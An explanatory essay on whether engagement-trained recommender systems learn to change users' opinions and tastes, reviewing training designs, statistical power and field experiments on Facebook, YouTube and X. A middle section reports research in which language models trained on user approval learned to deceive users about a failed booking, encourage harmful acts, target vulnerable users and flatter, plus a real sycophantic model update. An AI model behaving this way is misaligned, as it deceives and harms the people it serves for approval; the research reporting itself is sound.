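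Retraining avoids part of the problem. Once a new policy is running, its records include what happens after A, and the next round of training can use them. Facebook's notification system did no better than its predecessor at first, but soon outperformed it as it retrained daily on data it had produced. A steering strategy could develop the same way, one step at a time, if the early steps already brought some gain.

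Other design choices limit which effects a system can credit to its recommendations. YouTube's 2018 system ignores unclicked videos when it updates its summary of the user, and its 2024 system assumes that later rewards depend only on what the user clicks. Neither system would credit a recommendation whose title changed someone's opinion without getting a click. The 2024 model also has only about 10,000 parameters. It could learn that a certain topic leads a certain age group to watch more later, but probably not a separate strategy for each person.

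For each request, Kuaishou's system sets eight weights on predictions such as watch time, likes and comments. It might learn that some people return sooner when comments count for more, but it doesn't pick videos, so it can't single out one that would change them.

Its method may also remove some of the reward for lasting changes. Return times vary with the day of the week, events in the news and how active a person already is, so Cai and colleagues divide each actual return time by a forecast. Suppose someone used to come back every 20 hours and the feed gets them to come back every 10. At first the ratio is 0.5, which counts as a success. If the forecast reflects people's recent behavior, it will eventually fall to 10 hours, and the ratio will return to 1. Training would then reward the change itself but not the months of frequent visits that follow.

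In the 2021 forum thread, Flodorner couldn't tell whether Facebook's notification system needed to plan ahead or whether a myopic bandit would have done as well. Gauci and colleagues describe a tool for answering this kind of question before training a system. It models how actions affect the recorded features of a user's state and how those features predict rewards. If no feature both responds to the system's actions and predicts its reward, engineers should reconsider how they set up the problem. If nothing about the user's state predicts the reward, a bandit is enough. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that if no feature helps predict the user's next state, reinforcement learning is no better than a supervised score.

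A system that passes this check has data suggesting a path from its actions through the user to its reward, like the paths Everitt and colleagues look for in their diagrams. The feature that responds to notifications might be a growing interest in a group, but it might also just be the number of notifications the person has already had that day. Gauci and colleagues describe the features only in general terms, but they do say that a related system for people who manage Facebook pages trained on several weeks of data and learned to identify those who would stay active with the help of notifications. That sounds more like finding suitable people than changing them.

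### How companies measure a lasting change

Launch experiments can reveal long-run effects that training misses. The best-documented case is the Google research on people who learn to ignore ads, or to pay more attention to them. Apart from the daily reshuffling of users, Hohnhold and colleagues used a simpler design with three stages:

1. Two groups see the same ads, to check that they behave alike.
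2. For several months, one group sees a changed version.
3. Both groups see the same ads again.

Any difference in clicking during the last stage must come from what people saw earlier. Without this stage, the researchers found it "basically impossible" to separate the lasting effect from the immediate one. Seasons and system updates kept changing the immediate effect, and even a small change could hide the lasting one.

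In ten tests of changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click approached its new level roughly exponentially, at about the same rate in each test. But each study took about three months, so Google had very little data. The team therefore built simple models that predict the lasting effect of a change from the quality of the ads. As Hohnhold and O'Brien explain, these models need only short-term measurements, so the company doesn't have to wait months for every decision.

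In 2011 Google changed the formula that ranks its ads to account for the long-term effect of showing each one. Google could not have observed how one poor ad affected one person's behavior months later, but it could measure the effect of ad quality on large groups and apply that estimate to every ad. This method gets around the objection that the long-run effect of a single recommendation is too small to find, though people designed the experiments and chose which qualities to consider.

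The effect of a feature can change over time even when users' tastes don't. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Novelty and Primacy* that people often try a new feature because it is new and then lose interest, while other features gain users as people get used to them. If the benefit of a ranking change grows over a month, users may therefore just be getting used to it.

### Whether the effect drowns in noise

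Freitas-Groff's doubt was that random noise would hide any benefit from changing people. A common rule of thumb makes it possible to check this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d in how many people return, at the usual 5% level of significance, an experiment needs about

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

people in each group, where p is the ordinary return rate. If half of all users return the next day, detecting a change of 0.01 percentage points takes 16 × 0.25 / 0.0001² = 400 million people per group. That is the number of people who use Kuaishou on an average day, so even Kuaishou would need twice its daily audience. Only a few platforms in the world are large enough for such a test.

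Yet Cai and colleagues describe a 0.01% change in retention as statistically significant on short-video platforms. Companies can detect smaller effects than the simple formula implies by observing the same people for many days and comparing their behavior with their own past behavior. If a company knew everyone's usual return rate exactly and each day's result were independent, 100 days of data would reduce the requirement from 400 million people per group to 4 million. Habits also change for unrelated reasons, so the real requirement is between the two.

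Larger effects are far easier to detect. Detecting a change of 0.05 percentage points, close to the gain from Kuaishou's new system, takes 16 million people per group even without these refinements. So large platforms can measure the average long-run effect of a whole ranking policy.

Knowing that a policy works doesn't reveal which of its choices caused the gain. If the gain of 0.05 points came in equal parts from changes to how often the feed shows each of 100 kinds of video, each kind would contribute 0.0005 points. Detecting an effect one hundredth the size takes 10,000 times as many observations, or 160 billion per group. Even if a single test could vary all 100 kinds at once, and each of Kuaishou's 400 million daily users counted as a new observation every day, the test would last more than two years. It would show only which kinds of video mattered on average, not which users they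 had affected.

Detecting the gain takes far fewer people if all of it comes from one user in a hundred, whose return rate rises by 5 points when the feed shows them one kind of video. A test on just these users would need 1,600 people per group. The company doesn't know in advance who they are, and if it checked 10,000 combinations of user and video, about 500 would appear to matter by chance. But a standard strict enough to prevent such errors would raise the requirement only to about 6,000 people per group.

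Noise would therefore make it hard for a system to learn to steer by nudging everyone slightly, as in Russell's scenario of hundreds of small nudges a day. It would be much less of an obstacle if a small, recognizable group responded strongly.

Training also moves a system toward whatever has done better so far, even if the difference isn't statistically significant, so the system responds to weak evidence but also to luck. YouTube's 2018 system limited the weight of any record to about 20. When the engineers raised the limit to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%. Chen and colleagues suggest that without a tight limit, the system may learn too much from a few choices that happened to earn high rewards.

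A more frequent reward reduces the noise, which is partly why companies train on watch time or satisfaction instead of waiting to see who returns. Cai and colleagues add immediate responses to their reward for the same reason. This makes steering harder to learn, because a change in the user then earns credit only if it shows up in those responses. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The companies' papers since then report engagement, satisfaction and retention, but not changes in what people want.

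### Language models that train on approval

Language models offer a comparison with more capable learners. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained several of them on the approval of simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, which gave the replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Training then made the approved kinds of reply more likely and the others less likely.

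Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When users wanted support for drug use or violence and rewarded the model for giving it, the model learned to encourage them. In another setting, a booking tool failed and the user did not see the error. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behavior.

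The researchers then made only 2% of users in the therapy conversations willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving the rest sensible advice. It did so even when that information didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible. The noise argument is weakest in this case, because a few recognizable people respond strongly.

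Most of this is learning rather than steering, because the model encouraged people who already wanted encouragement. The therapy conversations lasted only one exchange, so the model had no later response to improve.

A third setting comes closer to steering. Simulated users asked the model whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and then decided. The simulation assumed that users who went ahead would have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It earned approval by changing what users did next, in conversations of only two steps. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic, because the simulated users were built to reward the harmful choice.

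The booking experiment also shows that when designers block one route to a reward, a model can learn another. The researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, which stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings. It instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Both behaviors spared the user from hearing about the error. As with the feed whose owners removed extreme posts, this switch is evidence of what training had selected for, in this case approval.

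Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the change because scores were no worse after training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, any difference disappeared. The model's written reasoning sometimes showed a willingness to deceive people, supposedly for their own good. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, so it is weak evidence of planning.

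They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behavior didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. For now, the result supports the view that a longer horizon gives a system more to gain from steering but also makes steering harder to learn.

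All the users in these experiments were simulated, but on April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering to real users. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and it noted that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the new model, so OpenAI released it. The company's own experiments had thus acted as an outer loop that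 selected the model users approved of.

OpenAI didn't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The episode also could have happened without any steering, since people can reward flattery the moment they see it. In reallyeli's simpler explanation, people can reward extreme posts just as immediately.

### What carries over to ranking systems

Like the language models, ranking systems train on responses from the people they serve, which is the source of the problem. Williams and colleagues note that recommenders also usually learn from repeated deployment or simulated users. A ranking system can also tailor its choices to a small group, since it has far more data about each person than a short conversation reveals. The average results of an A/B test could hide serious harm to such a group, just as average test scores hid it with the language models.

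A recommender probably wouldn't learn to steer users as quickly as Llama did. Llama had been trained on a vast amount of human writing before the experiment began, so it could already imitate how people encourage, reassure and mislead one another. The experiment's training only had to make some of this behavior more common. A recommender trained on clicks has to learn what changes people by trying it on them. It also can only choose among posts that other people have written, so it can't answer a user's particular doubts.

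A recommender has many opportunities to influence the same person, since it can show them hundreds of items a day over several years. But the training methods that companies have described mostly count rewards over hours or days, so they would miss much of the effect of slow influence. They are better suited to finding changes in a person that appear within the next few visits. Recommenders built on pretrained language models would start with more information about people, which could make those quick changes easier to find.

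## What field experiments show about users' opinions and tastes

A ranking system can gain from changing people only if its recommendations do change them. Researchers who build simulations assume this, and companies don't publish measurements of what their users want. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers change what real people see and then ask about their views. Most of these experiments concern politics, where Russell expected the worst effects.

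Critics of social media warn of *echo chambers*, in which people hear mostly from contacts who agree with them, and *filter bubbles*, in which a personalization algorithm keeps recommending the kind of thing someone has already seen and agreed with. *“Down the Rabbit Hole” of Vaccine Misinformation on YouTube* draws this distinction and cites researchers who blame both for deepening political divisions. Critics also warn of *radicalization paths*, popularly called rabbit holes, in which the recommendations favor a person's own side and become more extreme over time.

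These ideas lead to different predictions. If echo chambers polarize people, showing them fewer posts from like-minded friends should moderate their views. If filter bubbles polarize people, a feed without personalized ranking should be more varied and its readers less polarized. On a radicalization path, recommendations should become more extreme over time, and the viewer's opinions should follow. This pattern comes closest to Russell's chain of content that changes a person bit by bit. But a system that optimizes only for immediate clicks could produce any of these patterns, and an echo chamber can form without an algorithm.

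### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

In 2020 Meta worked with academics on a set of experiments with consenting American users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one of these experiments, which replaced some people's usual Facebook or Instagram feed with one that showed the newest posts first. It ran from late September to late December.

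People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uvcivil language, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. This broader range of content without the algorithm fits the idea of a filter bubble. But participants' opinions on issues, hostility toward the other party and political knowledge did not change significantly.

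Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested echo chambers over the same three months with 23,377 participants. For the treated group, they kept the ranked feed but lowered the scores of all posts, political or not, from friends, groups and pages that shared the person's political leaning. On a typical day, people in the control group saw 267 items, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while people in the treated group saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources.

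The researchers measured eight kinds of attitude after the election, including hostility between the parties, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and found no measurable change in any of them. The experiment was precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of a population to the 55th percentile. The researchers also looked for effects in particular groups, such as people with extreme views or poor digital skills, and found none in 272 comparisons.

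A further experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, as Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* describes. That didn't change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

A dispute over the chronological-feed experiment concerns its control group. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that during the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, so readers could easily have mistaken the emergency ranking for the normal one.

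Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around this time. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and were in force throughout the experiment, the share under the normal ranking would have been about 22% lower than in the chronological feed. This estimate is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods didn't match exactly, but it suggests that the changes explain only part of the difference.

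This criticism also applies to the finding about opinions, but less strongly. People with the chronological feed saw more untrustworthy posts than the control group, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit of hearing from more moderate friends. That difference would have been smaller if the control group had had the normal ranking. The criticism is weaker for Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, because the emergency ranking presumably applied to both of its groups.

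Some Facebook employees have said that the company later dropped the emergency measures for the sake of growth. If so, its staff chose a ranking for its effect on use and accepted more misinformation as a result. That would be selection by an outer loop, but not for changing anyone's opinions.

### Bots that follow YouTube's recommendations

Records of what people watch on YouTube reflect both their own choices and the system's suggestions. To separate the two, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people. They selected 125 histories, 93 of them with a lot of far-right videos, from a panel of American desktop users.

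For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Of the other three, one always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar and one picked at random from the homepage.

On average, the bots that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for people who watched centrist videos and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right ones. The bots' videos also didn't become noticeably more extreme over time, as they would on a path to radicalization.

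In a second experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to the history of someone with moderate tastes. Far-right videos had nearly disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 more videos. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90, and they took longer to disappear when the far-right history was longer.

YouTube's sidebar mostly followed the viewer's latest choices, as it would if the system only fitted recommendations to users' current tastes. This is some evidence against steering toward extremes, because a system that had learned to benefit from keeping people extreme should have recommended videos that drew a viewer who was turning moderate back toward the extreme.

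But bots have no opinions to change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the difference between the person's videos and the bots' to the person's own preference, which they take as given. If months of recommendations had already made someone more extreme, their method would count that change as the person's own preference. The experiments also cover only the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm and said it had cut watch time for borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. And the bots went through months of viewing in two or three days, which might have affected how the system responded.

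### People who follow slanted recommendations

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, studied people instead of bots. They built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 Americans in total. One was about gun control and the other three were about the minimum wage.

In the first three, participants started with one video and then chose each later video from four recommendations. A balanced version of the system offered two videos from each side. A slanted version offered three from the side of the video just watched and one from the other. People watched up to five videos, for an average of 23 minutes in total, and answered questions about the policy a week before and right after.

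Compared with the balanced version, the slanted version raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12, but opinions hardly changed. The clearest exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, in which slanted recommendations made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and made moderates who had started with a conservative video more conservative by 0.05. A shift of 0.05 would result if a fifth of the participants moved one step on every five-point question.

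Twenty-three minutes is short, but Liu and colleagues say that many experiments have changed opinions in less time. The median exposure was 101 seconds in a decade of comparable studies in the journal that published theirs. Their measure could also detect persuasion, since moderates' opinions responded to whether the *first* video was liberal or conservative.

A more serious limitation is that the two versions differed little in practice. Over four choices, a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points comes to between a quarter and a half of one video per person, which is probably too little to have changed many minds. Everyone given the other side's first video saw a different video, which may be why the first video had a clearer effect.

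The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment. The researchers chose the videos for participants, assigning a sequence that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. Liu and colleagues again report no substantial polarization. They had to build these sequences themselves because the real recommendations they collected from YouTube didn't form a radicalization path. Extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones, though another team they cite found a slight trend toward extremes.

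### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the Meta experiments, nearly everyone had been using a ranked feed before the researchers removed or altered it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also studied people who switched from a chronological feed to a ranked one. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked "For You" feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, without X's involvement, and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before it began and 3,759 had been using the ranked one.

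The table shows how people who switched differed from those who started on the same feed and stayed there, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that matter to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
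| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Follows a political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

All the differences in the first column except the last are statistically significant, and none in the second column are. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved people by only 0.02, and not back toward the left. A small sample can't explain the lack of a reversal, because the switching-off part of the study had three times as many people.

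The researchers also recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in the ranked feed and in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. Posts from political activists were 27% more common there, while posts from news organizations were 58% less common.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. People who switched to the ranked feed discovered conservative activists there and began to follow them, so they would keep seeing those activists' posts if they later returned to the chronological feed. The researchers checked this by looking at the chronological feeds that participants would have seen at the end of the study. These feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts if the participant had spent the seven weeks on the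 ranked feed.

This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the shift in opinions. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed shared their account names. Among them, the 3.7-point difference in following a conservative account amounts to about ten people. Opinions might also persist without the followed accounts, simply because people who have changed their minds don't change them back when the posts stop.

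The people in the two columns also differ. Only about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, which X users had to choose. These participants were older, better educated and more interested in news. The result held after adjusting for these differences, but Gauthier and colleagues concede that people who choose their own feed may have other traits, such as a desire for control, that make them react differently.

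Outside experts mostly praised the study. Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, called it a rare randomized experiment on a major platform. Science Media Centre Spain collected four other reactions. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism, considered the study rigorous but noted that seven weeks can't reveal the effect of years on social media. The philosopher Belén Laspra saw no evidence of mass manipulation. She thought the algorithm had influenced specific positions within people's existing political identities, since neither their party loyalties nor their hostility toward the other party changed. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), published by Roland Hodler's own university, St. Gallen, suggests that such identities may take much longer than several weeks to shift.

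The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi thinks the algorithm promotes whatever is highly engaging, which in that place and year happened to be conservative content, and that the change in attitudes may be a by-product. Consistent with this, posts in the ranked feed averaged about 13,000 likes, compared with fewer than 3,000 in the chronological feed.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Neither Meta's experiments nor the one on X found a change in affective polarization, meaning how warmly people feel toward their own party and how coldly toward the other. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did find a change when they targeted the posts most likely to affect those feelings. They used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign.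 A language model identified posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and the extension moved these posts up or down.

People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer toward the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. Both shifts were small, a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale, but they happened in only ten days and without any change in the accounts people followed.

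The result supports the premise that ranking can change people. It also suggests that comparing average outcomes between whole feeds can miss such changes, because switching an algorithm on or off changes many things at once and some of the effects may cancel out. Facebook's chronological feed, for example, showed people less uncivil language but more untrustworthy news. A system that learned which posts change people, and in which direction, could have a larger effect than these averages suggest. But in this experiment the researchers chose the target. The extension wasn't trained to change feelings, and nobody measured whether colder feelings made people use X more later.

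### Whether tastes changed too

A ranking system isn't trained on users' opinions about Ukraine, so steering those opinions would help it score better on its training objective only if users also changed what they click on, watch or return for. Few experiments have measured such changes in behavior separately from changes in what the system shows users.

In the laboratory experiments reported in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius and colleagues showed people a recommender's predicted rating for a television program or a joke, then asked them to rate it right after watching or reading it. The researchers had made some of the predictions too high or too low. People's ratings moved toward the number they had seen. This effect, which psychologists call anchoring, was larger when the distortion was larger.

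Anchoring matters for feedback loops because if a system trains on ratings swayed by its own predictions, those ratings will partly confirm its mistakes. This is a simple case of performative prediction. But a rating given just after seeing a predicted one may not reflect a lasting taste, and most feeds don't display their predictions.

Changes in behavior in the field experiments are hard to interpret. When Nyhan and colleagues showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, people became more likely to respond to the ones they did see. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people seek out content they agree with. Seeing fewer of these posts may have strengthened people's taste for them, but the same result could occur if tastes didn't change. Lowering the scores of like-minded posts removes the lowest-scoring ones first, so the remaining posts would have been the ones each person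 was most likely to respond to anyway.

On Liu and colleagues' website, people's choices mostly reflected what the system offered. Participants with strong views chose 4 to 5 percentage points more videos from their own side than random choice would produce, while the slant of the recommendations shifted choices by 6 to 12 points. That shift was a change in exposure, and the experiment ended too soon to show whether people would later choose differently from a balanced list.

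The newly followed accounts on X are the closest thing to a lasting change in taste, since following someone is a request for more of their posts. But under Freitas-Groff's distinction, someone who follows an activist after seeing them in a ranked feed may only have discovered a person they would have liked anyway. Researchers could test this by showing both groups the same unfamiliar activists at the end of the seven weeks. If the ranked-feed group followed more of them, discovery alone would be a poor explanation.

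### The case that people choose what they see

Skeptics argue that people mostly find what they are looking for, and that recommendations explain little of what they consume. In studies reviewed by Liu and colleagues, people often reached political videos on YouTube through links on other websites, and viewers of extreme channels usually subscribed to them and were more likely to hold hostile views of women. Hosseinmardi and colleagues add that when the right-wing network Parler shut down, its users' consumption of conspiracy content barely changed, because they found it elsewhere. If removing a whole platform has so little effect, changing the order of posts on another seems unlikely to matter much.

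The second part of the case is that people's opinions are hard to change even when their feeds change. Nyhan and colleagues found that political posts made up only about 7% of what the typical American user saw on Facebook, and people also get information from friends, television and the rest of the internet. Persuasion usually has small, temporary effects, perhaps especially small during a heated election. So a platform can remove a third of someone's like-minded posts for three months without changing their politics.

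Feeds are also less like filter bubbles than many people think. A large minority of American Facebook users, about one in five, got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. The X feed that Epstein and colleagues studied promoted posts that conflicted with many users' values.

If this reading is right, steering users' political views would be a poor strategy for a ranking system, and there is now much better evidence for Freitas-Groff's original doubt than he had in 2021.

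The weak point in the skeptics' argument is the assumption that people's demand is independent of the recommendation system. What someone wants to watch today may depend on what a system recommended last year. On X, the algorithm changed subscriptions and followed accounts, which skeptics count as evidence of people's own choices. A study that starts with people's current preferences can't measure how much of them came from earlier recommendations.

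### Users who had already changed

Participants in the experiments that removed or weakened an algorithm had often been using ranked feeds for years. If a feed had already changed them, taking it away for a few weeks might not undo the change, so the experiment could miss it. Similarly, stopping someone's Spanish lessons for three months wouldn't show whether the lessons had taught them any Spanish.

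The experiment on X provides evidence for this objection. A study that had only switched the algorithm off would have found no effect on political attitudes, as Guess and colleagues did. Other evidence suggests that brief exposure can have lasting effects. For example, sleep reminders in China raised people's use of an app for weeks.

Nyhan and colleagues accept that their design can't capture the effects of earlier use or of many years on Facebook. Their results were no different for people who had joined more recently, which partly answers this concern, because newer users should have reacted more if long exposure had made people unresponsive. But by 2020 even a fairly new user might have had plenty of time to change, and the feed may affect people when they first join in ways that none of these experiments could observe.

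They also point out that, for ethical reasons, they reduced exposure to like-minded sources instead of increasing it, which might have had a larger effect. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study from 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. They suggest that deactivation cut people off from the accounts they followed, which a chronological feed doesn't do. Deactivation also cut them off from everything else on Facebook, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of ranking.

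Averages may hide a small group that reacts strongly. If a feed moved 2% of its users by one standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average would move by 0.02 standard deviations. That is about the smallest change in hostility between the parties that Nyhan and colleagues could detect. They also looked for differences by traits such as ideology and age, but those traits might not identify the people at risk. The language models trained on simulated users' approval learned to identify a vulnerable 2% without labels.

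Finally, the people in every group share a platform. Clementson argues that people who post learn from the ranking which posts will spread widely, and that this gradually changes what gets posted for everyone to see. An experiment that compares two groups of readers can't detect a change that affects both.

These replies are good reasons not to treat the null results as proof that feeds are harmless, but they don't show that large effects exist. The best evidence of an effect on opinions is a shift of about a tenth of a standard deviation, measured on one platform during one summer among people who had chosen to avoid its algorithm. Longer experiments with new users would help, but researchers can't easily find people who have never used a ranked feed or keep a control group away from one for years.

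### Effects that training may not have selected

These experiments all compare people who see different posts, so they can test whether a ranking policy changes people, but not whether training produced the policy *because* of those changes.

X's shift to the right could have come about in several ways. Conservative activists may have been getting more likes and replies at the time, so a system trained on immediate responses promoted them. People at the company may have preferred a ranking that favored the activists' posts, and Gauthier and colleagues list the owner's preferences among the things their results depend on. The third possibility, and the only one that would be steering, is that the system gained from the shift itself because people who moved to the right went on to use X more.

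Use of X and conservative opinions both rose when the researchers switched the algorithm on. But the ranked feed also showed people more entertainment and more popular posts, which could explain the increase in use even if opinions hadn't changed. Immediate popularity is the more likely explanation because X's published ranking code gives a post no credit for later visits, though the company could still have chosen a ranking that kept people coming back, based on its own tests.

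To find out, someone with access to the system would have to experiment on its training as well as on its users. They could train one version on the responses of people who had used its recommendations for months, and another on the responses of people it had never served, reshuffling the second group often enough that this version never benefited from changes it had caused. If both versions promoted conservative activists equally, the shift in opinion would be a by-product. If only the first did, they would still have to check whether it was adapting to users who had already changed or giving up clicks now to change them. None of the experiments on Facebook, YouTube or X included this comparison.

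## How creators and users adapt to the ranking

The experiments on Facebook, YouTube and X changed which posts people saw, but not which posts other people had written. Ranking can also affect what people write, because anyone who posts regularly can see which of their posts spread and may write more like those. If they do, the supply of posts changes for everyone, including readers who have gone back to a chronological feed.

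Clementson calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" for this reason. He argues that the shift in supply can do serious harm even if experiments on short-term persuasion keep producing mixed results.

Suppose a fifth of the posts on a platform are angry, and the ranking gives each angry post 1.5 times as many views as a calm one. Angry posts then get 27% of the views. If people adjust what they write each month so that the angry share of posts matches its share of the previous month's views, it rises to 27% after one month, 36% after two and 65% after five, without anyone changing their mind about anything. If researchers now give some readers a chronological feed, 65% of the posts in it are angry, compared with 74% in the ranked feed. The experiment measures this difference of 9 percentage points but not the 45-point rise that both groups have experienced.

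The example assumes that everybody copies success and that anger never loses its advantage, so the strength of Clementson's argument depends on how much real people respond to the attention they get. Munger, a political scientist, thinks they respond a lot. In a reply to the Meta election studies, he called audience feedback on producers "by far the largest effect", though he based this on his own model of supply and demand, not a measurement.

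### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

The best-known case began in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favor interaction between friends and family over passive viewing. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to describe what followed. Facebook measured success in points, with 1 for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. It then applied multipliers that depended on how the people involved knew each other. Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users' well-being. According to the documents, Facebook was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017, and staff feared people might eventually leave.

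That fall, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. A BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking the post or arguing about race. News videos and articles about animals and self-care had trouble spreading. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform.

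Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative, and it blamed the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

These reports come from sources with a stake in the matter. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and a political party may want to blame an algorithm for its own nastier messaging. But Facebook's own data scientists took the complaints seriously and wrote that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Facebook replied publicly that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

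The figures from outside the company are inconclusive. Insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and social issues rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with clashes over Catalan independence. In the United States, shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of Democratic ones, according to a study covered in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. The researchers said the cause was difficult to know, and the ranking could have had this effect without any party changing what it wrote. Partisan sites also didn't always do better than others. Breitbart, a right-wing news site, lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, while ABC News lost 12%.

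### How much creators respond

Creators have something to gain from hostility. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* analyzed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by politicians and news media and found that people shared posts about the opposing political side more than posts about their own. The increase in shares associated with references to the other side was 4.8 times as large as the increase associated with negative emotional language.

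Attention affects how much people post. Srinivasan (2023) studied two billion Reddit posts and a sample from TikTok, and found that people who had a post go viral more than doubled their output for a month. Platforms can plan for this. LinkedIn engineers propose in *Feedback Shaping* (Tu, Lo and colleagues, 2021) that feed ranking take creators' interests into account, because a supply of good posts keeps readers coming.

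There is less agreement about whether attention changes *what* people post. In *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026) analyzed an experiment in which Twitter showed some users' posts to more people. Users differed widely in how they responded to the extra engagement. In *Metrics in action*, Mukerjee, Yang and Peng (2023) used 2.2 million Facebook posts from 2015 to 2019 to study 29 American news outlets and found similar differences. Engagement with a topic affected later coverage overall, but a few right-wing outlets, including Breitbart, responded more than the rest.

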